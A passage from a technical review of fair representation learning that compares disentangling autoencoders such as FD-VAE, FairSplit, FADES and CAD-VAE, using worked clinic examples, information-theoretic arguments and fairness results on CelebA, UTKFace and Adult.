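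If even the best possible classifier cannot predict the attribute from the remaining coordinates, they contain no information about it, whether or not the reserved coordinate captures it fully. In practice, the adversary may miss information that a better classifier would find. Ding and colleagues designed Guided-VAE for editing images and did not test fairness. Without the adversary, changing the gender coordinate of a generated face also changed its smile and sunglasses. Adding the adversary reduced these unwanted changes.

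*Learning Fair Representation via Distributional Contrastive Disentanglement* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduces FarconVAE, which avoids adversaries because their training can be unstable. It compares pairs of examples with the same target label but different protected attributes, such as an ill woman and an ill man. The loss pulls their target latents together and pushes their protected latents away from each other and from the target latents. The decoder must also rebuild each example from its own protected latent and the other example's target latent, which discourages the encoder from storing information about sex in the target latents.

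A perfect score on this loss would not guarantee independence. Two codes can be far apart and still carry the same information, as u and u + 10 do. Both members of a pair also have the same diagnosis, so a target latent that encodes only the diagnosis matches perfectly within every pair, even though it still carries information about sex. The pairing therefore suits equalized odds better than demographic parity.

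On the Adult census data, FarconVAE predicted income with 84.7% accuracy, and a linear probe identified gender from the target latent 67.4% of the time. About 67% of the people in Adult are men, so the probe did little better than always predicting "man". This is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks, because men are the majority at both income levels: about 61% of the lower earners and 85% of the higher earners, using the base rates given earlier. Even a probe given everyone's exact income would predict "man" every time and score 67%. The result is therefore consistent with a parity gap of almost 20 points. On the smaller German credit dataset, the probe's accuracy varied too much to interpret, with a standard deviation of at least 13 points across ten runs.

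### When the target and the protected attribute are independent

Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019) ran the largest study of disentanglement and fairness, *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*. They assumed that the target and protected attributes are independent, and that neither the encoder nor the classifier has access to protected labels. They took 12,600 models of six types from an earlier study. The models had been trained on seven datasets of simple images in which every factor, such as colour or position, was known. They then trained more than 90,000 classifiers, treating each pair of factors in turn as the target and protected attributes.

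A classifier can be unfair even when the target and protected factors are unrelated. For example, if it misclassifies the shape of red objects more often than that of blue ones, its predictions depend on colour. Locatello and colleagues measured how far the distribution of predictions shifted when they fixed the protected factor. The shift reached 15–25% on five of the seven datasets. It was generally smaller for models that scored higher on disentanglement, which means storing different factors in different coordinates. This correlation held for five of the six disentanglement scores. It became weaker when they compared models of similar accuracy, and on one dataset it disappeared for several scores.

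Accuracy was also a useful guide to fairness: the most accurate classifier from a group trained on different codes was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time. But this finding depends on the assumption that the target and protected attributes are independent, in which case a perfect classifier satisfies demographic parity. In the 80/20 clinic, disease and sex are related, so a perfect classifier violates parity, and selecting for accuracy could make parity worse. The study is good evidence that mixing factors in a code can cause unfairness, but it doesn't cover related attributes like these.

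### Why the two parts cannot both be perfect

In that case the aims of a two-part split contradict each other. Suppose z_t determines the target Y, and z_p determines the protected attribute A. Anyone who has z_t then knows Y, which provides information about A and therefore about z_p. In symbols,

$$I(z_t;z_p) \ge I(Y;A)$$

If Y and A are correlated, the right-hand side is above zero, so the two parts cannot be independent, and more data or a better encoder would not change this. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) point out in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* that the dependence remains even when every example has a label for both attributes.

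In the simplest perfect split for the 80/20 clinic, z_t records only the diagnosis and z_p records only sex, so their mutual information is I(Y;A), or 0.278 bits. Ill women and healthy men each make up 40% of patients, and healthy women and ill men 10% each. After shuffling, each combination makes up 25%. A discriminator that labels the two common combinations "original" would be right 65% of the time, so a total correlation penalty would keep changing the encoder even though the split was already perfect.

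The penalty can reach zero only if at least one part becomes worse at its own task:

| | Best accuracy for disease from z_t | Best accuracy for sex from z_p | Dependence between parts | Parity gap of the best classifier on z_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts perfect | 100% | 100% | 0.278 bits | 60 points |
| Independent parts, z_p perfect | 70% | 100% | 0 bits | 0 points |
| Independent parts, z_t perfect | 100% | 70% | 0 bits | 60 points |

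When z_p is perfect, z_t can do no better than the three-value code from plain removal. When z_t is perfect, the parts are independent, but the split does not improve demographic parity because z_t still contains the information about sex that z_p lacks. A low total correlation therefore does not show that a model is fair. Adversaries in both directions are even stricter, because if both succeed, neither part can exceed 70%.

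Funke and colleagues used a linear example, with two attributes whose correlation is 0.8 in training, to calculate how much forcing the two latents to be independent worsens prediction. Ordinary regression explained 91.9% of the variance in the attributes, but only 87.6% on new data without the correlation, because it had used each attribute to help predict the other. With independent latents, these figures fell to 69.8% and 65.0%.

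They solve this by requiring independence only after conditioning on an attribute, so that I(z_t;z_p|Y) = 0 and I(z_t;z_p|A) = 0. This explained 90.9% of the variance in both cases. The perfect split in the clinic satisfies both conditions. But its z_t is the diagnosis-only code described earlier, so conditional independence resolves the contradiction if the goal is equalized odds, but not if it is demographic parity.

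### Recent two-part models

Newer models change how the split is made or used. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness across domains*, separate protected factors from both content and visual style, such as photograph or comic. They replace the protected factor with random values, rather than just deleting it, and decode the result into new training images with the same target label. They then train a classifier on both the original and generated images. They report improving on the strongest competing methods by about 1% in accuracy and 2–7% in fairness.

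*FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) sets the size of each part during training. For each coordinate of the latent code, it measures the variance V_Y among examples with the same target label and the variance V_A among examples with the same protected attribute. It averages V_A/(V_Y + V_A) over recent batches and assigns the coordinate to the target part if the average is above ½. A coordinate that is nearly constant among ill patients and among healthy ones, but varies widely within each sex, therefore goes to the target part.

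A second term in the loss uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence that needs no adversary. HSIC uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two codes are. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only when two variables are independent. Training reduces the HSIC between the target part and the protected attribute, and increases it between the protected part and that attribute.

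The paper tests whether the protected part is necessary. The task was to predict whether annotators had labelled a CelebA face attractive. Gender was the protected attribute, and the base rates for the two genders differed by 40 points. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones.

| Version | Average precision | Demographic parity gap (points) | Coordinates the classifier uses |
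|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 84.5% | 52.8 | 512 |
| HSIC penalty on the whole code | 80.7% | 26.6 | 512 |
| Split, with no loss on the protected part | 80.1% | 22.2 | 391 |
| Full FairSplit | 80.4% | 18.3 | 334 |

The full split has a gap 8 points smaller than the version that only suppresses gender, with almost the same average precision. This is fairly direct evidence that a separate protected part helps, at least on this dataset. But most of the reduction comes from the HSIC penalty, and the remaining gap is large.

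On Adult, FairSplit reduced the parity gap from 19.4 points to 1.0, but Shkabrii and colleagues mention that its scores cluster in a narrow range below 0.5. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, it would predict a low income for nearly everyone, which is enough to make the gap small. At the cut-off that produced the largest gap, the gap was 19.8 points.

The paper also proves an upper limit on the gap between groups in the classifier's average outputs. The limit shrinks as the target part becomes smaller or less dependent on the protected attribute. It applies only to linear classifiers, so a nonlinear probe could still recover gender from the target part.

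The contradiction between the two parts also affects FairSplit. In an experiment that varied only the base-rate gap, increasing it from 5 to 45 points raised the loss of average precision from 0.9 to 6.7 points. If a coordinate reflects disease and sex equally well, its value is close to ½, and the program has to assign the whole coordinate to one part or the other.

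## Adding a third subspace for shared information

Some information is related to both the target and protected attributes. If a representation has only two latents, putting this information in the target latent makes the representation unfair, and putting it in the protected latent loses it for prediction. Park and colleagues measured this loss by training FFVAE on CelebA photographs, with sex as the protected attribute, and predicting from each part of its code whether annotators had labelled a face attractive. Accuracy was 67.4% from the part FFVAE discards and 62.2% from the part it keeps.

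Park, Hwang and colleagues introduced their three-part design in a 2020 preprint, *README*, and Park and colleagues published the conference version in May 2021. They called the model the fairness-aware disentangling variational autoencoder, or FD-VAE. Later three-part designs build on it. For example, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CAD-VAE*, cite FD-VAE as one of two methods that their model advances.

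### How FD-VAE trains

The code has 60 coordinates, 20 each for the target latent z_t, the protected latent z_p and the shared latent z_m. Training maximizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{VAE} - \alpha\,TC(z_t,z_p,z_m) - \gamma\,\big(L_{CLS} + \lambda L_{ADV}\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary VAE objective, with a decoder that receives all three latents. The second is the total correlation between them, which a discriminator estimates from shuffled codes as in FFVAE. The bracket is new, and Park and colleagues call it the decorrelation loss. It has two components:

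$$L_{CLS} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log c_Y(y\mid z_t) + \log c_A(a\mid z_p)\big]$$

$$L_{ADV} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log h_A(a\mid z_t) + \log h_Y(y\mid z_p)\big]$$

Here c_Y and c_A are classifiers that predict the target from z_t and the protected attribute from z_p. The encoder is trained to improve their predictions. The adversaries h_A and h_Y predict the protected attribute from z_t and the target from z_p, and the encoder is trained to make them fail, as with gradient reversal. A grid search over many combinations of settings led to the weights α = 50, γ = 5 and λ = 2.

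Suppose the encoder receives a photograph of a woman with red lipstick whom the annotators labelled attractive.

1. The encoder computes a mean and a standard deviation for each of the 60 coordinates and draws a code. The decoder rebuilds the photograph from the whole code, so the colour of the lipstick has to be somewhere in it.
2. The classifier c_Y predicts "attractive" from her z_t, and c_A predicts "woman" from her z_p. The program adjusts the encoder to make both predictions more accurate.
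3. The adversary h_A predicts her sex from z_t, and h_Y predicts her attractiveness label from z_p. The program adjusts the encoder to make both predictions less accurate.
4. The discriminator compares her code with shuffled ones, and the program adjusts the encoder to make the two kinds harder to tell apart.

Lipstick is evidence about both attributes, so the decorrelation loss can penalize storing it in either z_t or z_p. Suppose that storing more of it in z_t reduces the loss of c_Y at a rate of 0.3 and the loss of h_A at a rate of 0.2. With λ = 2, the encoder's loss changes at a rate of −0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the encoder does better without lipstick in z_t. Suppose also that storing more of it in z_p reduces the loss of c_A at a rate of 0.4 and the loss of h_Y at a rate of 0.25. The encoder's loss then changes at a rate of −0.4 + 2 × 0.25 = 0.1, so the encoder does better without lipstick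 in z_p too.

No classifier or adversary receives the shared subspace z_m during this stage, so the decorrelation loss neither rewards nor penalizes encoding lipstick there, and the decoder can still use it. Shared information therefore ends up in z_m only because it helps reconstruction. If a feature predicted both attributes but barely changed the reconstructed pixels, keeping it in any subspace would do little to reduce the overall loss.

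Whether a feature counts as shared depends partly on λ, which the researcher chooses. With λ = 1 instead of 2, the same lipstick would bring a net gain in z_t (0.3 − 0.2) and in z_p (0.4 − 0.25), so it would no longer be confined to z_m. The objective doesn't reserve z_m for shared information, so z_m can also encode the background, the lighting and anything else the decoder needs.

The third subspace does not remove the conflict between the two original parts. The classifier c_Y still rewards a z_t that predicts the target perfectly by itself, while h_A penalizes any information about sex. Jang and Wang later changed this by giving the shared latent to both label classifiers. In FD-VAE, z_m helps afterwards, by preserving information that a second training stage can try to recover.

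FD-VAE is also less flexible than FFVAE. It needs target labels to learn the code, so each new target requires training a new encoder.

### How FD-VAE makes predictions

After training, the program freezes the encoder and discards z_p. It can't simply pass z_m to a classifier, because z_m contains information about sex. A single neural network layer f therefore re-encodes z_m into 20 new numbers, z_n = f(z_m). The program adds these to z_t, coordinate by coordinate, and a classifier c predicts the target from the sum. The layer and the classifier train together to maximize

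$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log c(y\mid z_t + f(z_m)) - \log h(a\mid f(z_m))\big]$$

while a new adversary h trains to predict sex from z_n. If the woman in the photograph has 0.8 in the first coordinate of z_t and 0.3 in the first coordinate of z_n, the classifier receives 1.1 in that position. Making a prediction requires only her photograph, since the program uses labels for sex only in training.

Re-encoding could, for example, recover the sex-adjusted bone density described earlier. Suppose one coordinate of z_m records bone density, which averages 0 for women and 2 for men, with the same spread within each sex. Another coordinate records sex as 0 for women and 1 for men. The layer can then compute density − 2 × sex. A woman with a density of 0.5 and a man with a density of 2.5 both get 0.5, because each is half a unit above the average for their sex. If z_m contained only density, the layer would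 have nothing to subtract and could hide sex only by suppressing density too.

Re-encoding is plain removal on a smaller scale, and it depends just as much on the strength of the adversary. This adversary also receives only z_n, whereas the final classifier receives z_t + z_n. Two codes can each contain no information about sex and still reveal it together, as in the example of the two coins and the announcement. Adding the codes does not prevent this, because if heads is 1 and tails is 0, the sum is 1 exactly when the coins differ.

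### Results on CelebA

Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide on CelebA because the attractiveness labels are unevenly split between women and men. *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022), a later paper with the same lead author, includes counts for the training images, in which annotators labelled 68% of the women and 28% of the men attractive. A rule that called every woman attractive and every man unattractive would be right about 70% of the time. The test images have a similar distribution, so a model can score well by relying on sex.

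Park and colleagues therefore introduced equalized accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates of both groups:

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\big(TPR_0 + TNR_0 + TPR_1 + TNR_1\big)$$

This has the same effect as testing on equal numbers of attractive women, unattractive women, attractive men and unattractive men. The rule that ignores the face classifies two of these four groups correctly, so its equalized accuracy is 50%.

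| Method | Attractive men detected | Attractive women detected | Equal opportunity gap (points) | Equalized odds gap (points) | Accuracy | Equalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 54.3% | 81.5% | 27.2 | 28.7 | 70.6% | 65.3% |
| FFVAE | 53.9% | 68.9% | 15.0 | 16.6 | 62.2% | 59.2% |
| FFVAE trained with target labels | 60.4% | 76.1% | 15.6 | 17.2 | 66.3% | 63.2% |
| Adversarial removal | 63.9% | 71.6% | 7.6 | 10.7 | 64.5% | 62.8% |
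| FD-VAE | 66.2% | 67.6% | 1.3 | 4.9 | 64.1% | 63.5% |

FD-VAE has by far the smallest gaps. Its accuracy is 6.5 points below the plain VAE's, but its equalized accuracy is only 1.8 points lower. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from predictions that relied on sex, which a fair model should not make. Compared with adversarial removal, FD-VAE cuts the equalized odds gap by more than half at almost the same accuracy. But the table has only one result for each method, so we can't tell whether a stronger adversary would have achieved the same trade-off.

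FD-VAE narrowed the gaps between men and women partly by doing worse on the group that the plain VAE had classified more accurately. It detected 12 percentage points more of the men labelled attractive than the plain VAE did, but 14 points fewer of the women. Among people labelled unattractive, accuracy rose from 47.5% to 55.8% for women and fell from 77.8% to 64.4% for men.

Park and colleagues left demographic parity to an appendix, arguing that it doesn't ensure fairness when the groups have different base rates. From the published rates and the base rates in the training images, we can estimate that FD-VAE calls about 60% of the women and 44% of the men attractive. This parity gap of about 16 points compares with about 41 for the plain VAE. FD-VAE comes close to equal opportunity, but its gap is still large for a user who needs demographic parity.

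The advantage was smaller when the protected attribute was whether a person was young. FD-VAE had an equal opportunity gap of 3.7 points and an equalized odds gap of 1.9, with 65.5% accuracy. Adversarial removal had the same accuracy and gaps of 5.8 and 4.9. There was less unfairness to correct, since the plain VAE's gaps were only 9.7 and 11.3.

The 2020 preprint also includes a case in which FD-VAE narrowed the equal opportunity gap mainly by detecting the target in fewer women. The target was wavy hair, with sex as the protected attribute. The plain VAE detected wavy hair in 52.7% of the women who had it and missed it in nearly all the men, a gap of 47.1 points. FD-VAE reduced the gap to 13.4 points, but it detected wavy hair in only 17.2% of the women and 3.8% of the men who had it. Its accuracy was 66.1%, while its equalized accuracy was 52.9%, barely better than guessing.

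### Results on UTKFace

UTKFace contains 23,705 photographs labelled by age, ethnicity and gender. Park and colleagues trained on 10,000 of them, selected so that gender correlated strongly with the label being predicted. For the ethnicity task, men made up four-fifths of the Caucasian faces and one-fifth of the others. For the age task, men made up one-fifth of the under-35s and four-fifths of the older group. The correlation is about as strong as the one between disease and sex in the 80/20 clinic.

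The 2,400 test images were balanced, so gender did not help predict ethnicity or age. The accuracy limits that follow from unequal base rates therefore do not apply.

| Method | Ethnicity: equal opportunity gap | Ethnicity: equalized odds gap | Ethnicity: accuracy | Age: equal opportunity gap | Age: equalized odds gap | Age: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 16.1 | 17.4 | 65.2% | 24.6 | 29.8 | 60.7% |
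| FFVAE | 6.6 | 8.3 | 59.4% | 13.6 | 17.2 | 54.5% |
| Adversarial removal | 6.5 | 4.6 | 60.8% | 11.5 | 13.2 | 54.7% |
| FD-VAE | 2.3 | 1.1 | 60.3% | 2.0 | 2.9 | 54.1% |

On ethnicity, FD-VAE again had the smallest gaps, with about the same accuracy as the other fairness methods. On age, as described earlier, every fairness method did little better than guessing.

Since a fair classifier could be perfect here, the low accuracy must come from the codes or the training. The β-VAE, which is trained without gender labels, also fell to 54.3% accuracy on age. Park and colleagues deleted the few coordinates of its code that correlated most with gender, which may explain some of that loss. Its training also pushes the coordinates to be independent, which may explain the rest. Either way, much of the age information was lost even in a model with no shared latent and no adversary for gender.

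The test set is also small for measuring gaps of this size, with about 600 images for each combination of target and gender. Even if a classifier's true detection rates for men and women were identical, chance alone would typically produce a measured gap of 2 or 3 points. FD-VAE's equal opportunity gaps are therefore indistinguishable from zero. On age, the other methods' gaps are clearly larger, but a difference of a point or two between methods could be due to chance.

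### What the shared latent contributes

Park and colleagues added the components of FD-VAE to FFVAE one at a time and tested each version on CelebA, with attractiveness as the target and sex as the protected attribute. The last column below is the average of the four group rates they published for each version.

| Version | Equal opportunity gap (points) | Equalized odds gap (points) | Accuracy | Equalized accuracy |
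|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFVAE | 15.0 | 16.6 | 62.2% | 59.2% |
| Two latents with the decorrelation loss | 3.4 | 5.7 | 64.1% | 64.4% |
| Three latents, z_m dropped | 1.8 | 2.1 | 60.3% | 60.5% |
| Three latents, z_m used unchanged | 19.8 | 20.8 | 67.1% | 63.3% |
| Three latents, z_m re-encoded (FD-VAE) | 1.3 | 4.9 | 64.1% | 63.5% |

The results for the three versions show that z_m contains both useful and unfair information. Without z_m, the classifier has the smallest equalized odds gap and the lowest accuracy. Adding z_m unchanged raises accuracy by 6.8 points but produces a larger gap than FFVAE's. Re-encoding it keeps 3.8 of those points and removes most of the gap.

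The case for re-encoding z_m is stronger under equalized accuracy, where the re-encoded version does as well as the unchanged one (63.5% against 63.3%). So the only accuracy that re-encoding lost had come from the correlation between sex and attractiveness. The re-encoded version also scores 3 points higher than the version without z_m, so z_m did contain evidence about attractiveness that z_t lacked.

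The version with only two latents is a harder comparison for FD-VAE, with the same accuracy, slightly higher equalized accuracy and an equalized odds gap only 0.8 points larger. Sampling error alone is roughly 0.8 points for each fairness gap. The equal opportunity gap differs by 2.1 points, which is still less than twice the difference that sampling error could easily produce. The experiment therefore shows that z_m holds useful information once the model has a third subspace, but not that a three-part split works much better than a two-part split with the same losses.

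The third subspace may have moved information out of z_t, and re-encoding may have brought it back. Accuracy from z_t fell from 64.1% to 60.3% when Park and colleagues introduced z_m, and returned to 64.1% when they added the re-encoded z_m. The size of the latents may also matter. In the preprint, each part of FFVAE's code has 30 coordinates. If the two-latent version used the same sizes, its target latent had 30 coordinates, while FD-VAE's z_t has 20.

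Most of the reduction in the equalized odds gap relative to FFVAE came from the adversaries. In the preprint, the FFVAE baseline had slightly different results, with a gap of 17.5 points and 62.7% accuracy. Adding only the two classifiers changed these to 16.2 points and 65.3%. Adding the adversaries as well reduced the gap to 5.7 points, with 64.1% accuracy.

Park and colleagues also tested the second stage without the new split, by re-encoding the part of the code that FFVAE normally discards and adding it to the part it keeps. Accuracy rose from 62.2% to 63.5%, but the equalized odds gap grew from 16.6 to 17.6 points. They concluded that the second stage improves only accuracy, and that the fairness gains come from how FD-VAE learns the code.

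### What each latent contains

To check whether the information had gone into the intended places, Park and colleagues predicted attractiveness and sex from each latent separately.

| Code | Accuracy for attractiveness | Accuracy for sex |
|---|---|---|
| FFVAE, part it keeps | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| FFVAE, part it discards | 67.4% | 76.7% |
| FD-VAE, z_t | 60.3% | 63.0% |
| FD-VAE, z_p | 56.6% | 67.3% |
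| FD-VAE, z_m | 67.2% | 68.9% |

The accuracies for sex are less impressive than they look, because always predicting "woman" would be right about 61% of the time. According to *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses the same dataset, 7,715 of the 19,962 CelebA test images show men.

The probe on z_t reaches 63.0%, only 1.7 points above that baseline, while a probe on the part that FFVAE keeps beats it by almost 8 points. FD-VAE therefore leaks much less information about sex through its target latent. The 1.7-point gap is too large to attribute to chance in a test set of this size, but it isn't necessarily a failure, because the attractiveness labels alone predict sex about 70% of the time.

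The protected latent is less convincing. It is meant to hold information about sex, but the probe on z_p is only 6 points above the baseline. The shared latent predicts sex better, and so does the part of FFVAE's code that is supposed to exclude sex. The adversary h_Y is one possible cause, since it penalizes anything in z_p that predicts attractiveness, including many features that distinguish women from men. But the correlation between the labels can't explain all of the lost information, because even a z_p independent of attractiveness could identify sex about 81% of the time given the base rates in the training images.

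The target latent z_t also falls far short of its accuracy limit. It predicts attractiveness correctly 60.3% of the time, whereas a z_t with no information about sex could reach about 83% if the photographs fully determined both labels. The real limit must be lower because annotators' opinions are noisy, but an ordinary image classifier can reach almost 80% on this task.

Park and colleagues correctly emphasize that z_t predicts attractiveness better than z_p does and that z_p predicts sex better than z_t does, a separation FFVAE does not achieve. But z_m predicts each attribute better than the latent dedicated to it. They take this as a sign that z_m contains the shared information. The same result would also be expected if z_m were merely the only block without an adversary and had collected the information removed from the other two. A block that stored some evidence only about attractiveness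 and other evidence only about sex could produce the same two accuracies without containing any shared information.

### A later test with a stronger encoder

Park and colleagues state that every result in their 2021 tables is the fairest they obtained, and they do not report how much results varied between training runs. Choosing the fairest of several results makes the gaps look smaller than they would be in a typical run.

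In 2022, Park and colleagues tested FD-VAE again as a baseline for a new method. They replaced its encoder with ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, and averaged the results over three runs. The other methods used the same encoder. For attractiveness and sex on CelebA, they found:

| Method | Equalized odds gap (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 27.8 | 79.6% |
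| Gradient reversal | 24.9 | 77.2% |
| Learning Not to Learn | 21.8 | 79.9% |
| FD-VAE | 15.1 | 76.9% |
| Fair distillation | 7.4 | 78.0% |
| FSCL+ | 6.5 | 79.1% |

FD-VAE's accuracy was almost 13 points higher than in the original experiment, but its equalized odds gap was three times as large. The standard deviation of the gap across the three runs was only 0.1 points, so an unlucky run is unlikely to explain the increase. The new encoder probably extracted more information about both attributes. The 2021 model also used different settings, weighting total correlation at 50 and the adversaries at 2, whereas a new grid search set both weights to 1. The very small gap in the original paper may have depended on a code that contained little information overall.

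FD-VAE still reduced the ordinary classifier's gap by almost half, though it lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, and it did much better than gradient reversal. Its advantage over gradient reversal was less consistent elsewhere. The 2022 paper covers nine combinations of target and protected attributes, including big noses, bags under the eyes and pairs of attributes, and FD-VAE had a smaller gap than gradient reversal in six of them. Learning Not to Learn, a form of plain removal that also minimizes the mutual information between the code and the protected attribute, had a smaller gap than FD-VAE in six of the nine, but was less accurate than FD-VAE in four of those six.

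The two methods with the smallest gaps in the table do not split the code. Fair distillation trains a second network to imitate the features of a first, while making those features more alike across groups. FSCL+, the method the 2022 paper introduces, moves the codes of photographs with the same target label closer together and separates those with different labels. It compares photographs with different labels only when the people in them are the same sex, so information about sex doesn't help to tell them apart. It also gives equal weight to each combination of target and sex, so the largest groups don't dominate training.

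## Later models with a shared latent: FADES and CAD-VAE

In FADES, which Jang and Wang presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024, the target latent no longer has to predict the target by itself, as it does in FD-VAE. One classifier predicts the target Y from z_t and z_m together, and another predicts the protected attribute A from z_p and z_m together. The aim is to make the two predictions independent given the shared latent:

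$$I(\hat{Y};\hat{A}\mid z_m) = 0$$

Ma and colleagues released CAD-VAE as a preprint in March 2025 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2026. It has the same aim as FADES but a different training method. Both models have a fourth latent, z_x, for features unrelated to either label, whereas FD-VAE can store those features in its shared latent.

| Latent | Intended contents when Y is smiling and A is gender | Symbol in FADES | Symbol in CAD-VAE |
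|---|---|---|---|
| Target, z_t | High cheeks, slightly open mouth | z_Y | z_Y |
| Protected, z_p | Baldness, facial structure | z_A | z_S |
| Shared, z_m | Lipstick, moustache | z_R | z_R |
| Irrelevant, z_x | Background | z_X | z_X |

The image models have 512 latent coordinates, with 32 each for z_t, z_p and z_m and the other 416 for z_x. Both papers report that reconstruction got worse when the three smaller latents had more than 64 coordinates each.

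### How sharing avoids the contradiction

In the 80/20 clinic, two independent latents cannot predict both disease and sex perfectly. Three can, if the shared latent has three values:

| Value of z_m | Ill women | Healthy women | Ill men | Healthy men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ill woman" | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Healthy man" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| "Undecided" | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The encoder chooses at random which 60 of the 80 ill women get the first value, and does the same for the healthy men. For the 80 undecided patients, z_t records the diagnosis and z_p records sex. For everyone else, z_t and z_p are set by coin tosses, which the classifiers ignore. The three latents are then independent, but z_t and z_m together determine every patient's diagnosis, and z_p and z_m together determine every patient's sex.

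After training, Jang and Wang give the downstream classifier only z_t and leave out the shared information, whereas FD-VAE cleans that information and reuses it. In the clinic, the classifier diagnoses the 80 undecided patients correctly and has a 50% chance of being right for each of the other 120, so its accuracy is 70%, the highest that demographic parity allows.

But z_t doesn't show which patients are undecided. Whether a patient is undecided is independent of sex, so a cleaned version of z_m could safely include it. Adding it would raise the information about disease from 0.12 bits to 0.4 bits, the maximum for a code without information about sex. Accuracy would stay at 70%, but doctors would know which predictions to trust.

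### How FADES estimates conditional mutual information

FADES has to measure how much the predicted target reveals about the protected attribute once z_m is fixed. Jang and Wang write this as a difference between two entropies:

$$I(\hat{Y};A\mid z_m) = H(\hat{Y}\mid z_m) - H(\hat{Y}\mid A,z_m)$$

They use the true label A here instead of the prediction Â because this makes training more stable. They calculate the corresponding quantity for Â and the true Y, and average the two. Calculating the first quantity for a female patient takes four steps.

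1. The program keeps her z_m and combines it with the z_t of every patient in the batch in turn. The classifier predicts the probability of disease for each combination, and the program averages these probabilities.
2. The program repeats this using only the z_t of the women in the batch.
3. It calculates the entropy of each average and subtracts the second from the first.
4. It does the same for every patient, averages the results and adjusts the encoder to reduce them.

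Suppose a batch contains two women and two men, and each person's target latent z_t is combined with the same woman's z_m. The resulting probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7 for the women and 0.3 and 0.1 for the men. The average over all four people is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The average over the women is 0.8, which has an entropy of 0.722 bits. The difference of 0.278 bits means that z_t still differs between the sexes in a way that affects the diagnosis. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 for both sexes, both averages would be 0.5 and the difference would be zero.

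This method has two weaknesses. Combining one patient's z_m with another's z_t makes sense only if the two latents are independent, so FADES needs a total correlation penalty on z_t, z_p and z_m. The estimate is also unreliable for small groups. If a batch contains only one man, his group average is his own prediction. A confident prediction has an entropy close to zero, so his contribution could be nearly 1 bit even if z_t contains no information about sex.

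The total correlation penalty also makes the new term partly redundant. If the three latents were completely independent, z_t and z_p would be independent given z_m, and so would the two predictions. The conditional term can help only with dependence that the discriminator does not detect.

### When the shared latent absorbs everything

Conditional mutual information is also zero if z_m records both the diagnosis and sex, because neither prediction can then add anything to what z_m already reveals. In that case z_t could be empty, and a downstream classifier that receives only z_t would have to guess. Jang and Wang therefore add a term to the loss, with weight β, that rewards uncertainty when only z_m is known:

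$$L_{reg} = -\big[H(\hat{Y}\mid z_m) + H(\hat{A}\mid z_m)\big]$$

Too much weight on this term is also harmful. In the three-value split above, H(Ŷ|z_m) is 0.4 bits because only 40% of patients are undecided. Removing all information from z_m would raise the entropy to 1 bit, but it would force the shared information back into z_t and z_p.

Jang and Wang tested this on the UTKFace photographs, predicting whether people were over 35, with gender as the protected attribute. They trained five models at each of several values of β. Accuracy and equalized odds were both best near β = 0.5. They suggest that higher values pushed the shared information into both of the other latents, as in the clinic.

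Ma and colleagues object that the two parts of the FADES loss conflict. The conditional mutual information term lowers H(Ŷ|z_m), while the β term raises it, so the outcome depends on their relative weights.

### How CAD-VAE trains

CAD-VAE has the same two label classifiers as FADES and adds two "opponent" classifiers. Like FD-VAE's adversaries, these are trained to predict A from z_t and Y from z_p. Training alternates between two stages.

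1. The program freezes the encoder and trains the opponents to predict as well as they can.
2. It freezes the opponents and trains the encoder to maximize the entropy of their predictions, as in the entropy loss of Sarhan and colleagues.

This differs slightly from gradient reversal, which rewards the encoder when an adversary makes wrong predictions with high confidence. A new probe could recover the protected attribute from such an encoder's output by reversing those predictions.

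Ma and colleagues describe the second stage as direct minimization of conditional mutual information. Their derivation starts from

$$I(\hat{Y};z_p\mid z_m) = H(\hat{Y}\mid z_m) - H(\hat{Y}\mid z_p,z_m)$$

They treat the first entropy as a constant, which leaves −H(Ŷ|z_p,z_m) to minimize. They then minimize −H(Ŷ|z_p) instead, on the grounds that

$$-H(\hat{Y}\mid z_p,z_m) \ge -H(\hat{Y}\mid z_p)$$

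The inequality is correct, but it makes the substitute a lower bound on the intended quantity, which can therefore stay high even when the substitute is reduced. Reducing an upper bound would force the intended quantity down.

The two coins give a counterexample. Let Y be one coin, z_p the other, and z_m the announcement of whether they match. An opponent that receives only z_p can predict Y no better than chance, so the loss is as low as it can be. But z_m and z_p together determine Y, so the conditional mutual information is 1 bit, the highest possible value. The total correlation penalty should penalize this case, because z_t would have to encode Y, and the three latents would then be as dependent as the two coins and the announcement. Any guarantee of conditional independence therefore comes from that penalty, not from the opponents.

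The first entropy isn't constant either, since the encoder produces z_m and can change it. The opponents do encourage a z_t with no information about A and a z_p with no information about Y. This is still useful for fairness because CAD-VAE's downstream classifier, like that of FADES, receives only z_t, as the preprint's appendix confirms.

### The relevance loss

CAD-VAE's other new component is a relevance loss, which Ma and colleagues designed to restrict z_m to shared information. It trains the encoder to increase

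$$I(\hat{Y};Y\mid z_m) = H(\hat{Y}\mid z_m) - H(\hat{Y}\mid Y,z_m)$$

and the corresponding quantity for A. The first entropy rewards uncertainty given z_m alone, as in FADES. To calculate the second, the program keeps a patient's z_m and substitutes the z_t of other patients with the same diagnosis. The predictions should then be confident and agree with one another. Ma and colleagues criticize FADES for unstable estimates from small batches, but this loss relies on the same kind of batch average.

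The relevance loss doesn't clearly favour a shared latent. In the 80/20 clinic, its target half reaches its best value, 1 bit, when z_t records every diagnosis and z_m is empty. The three-value split, which satisfies the original aim perfectly, scores only about 0.05 bits. The opponents discourage a z_t that records every diagnosis, because it predicts sex correctly 80% of the time.

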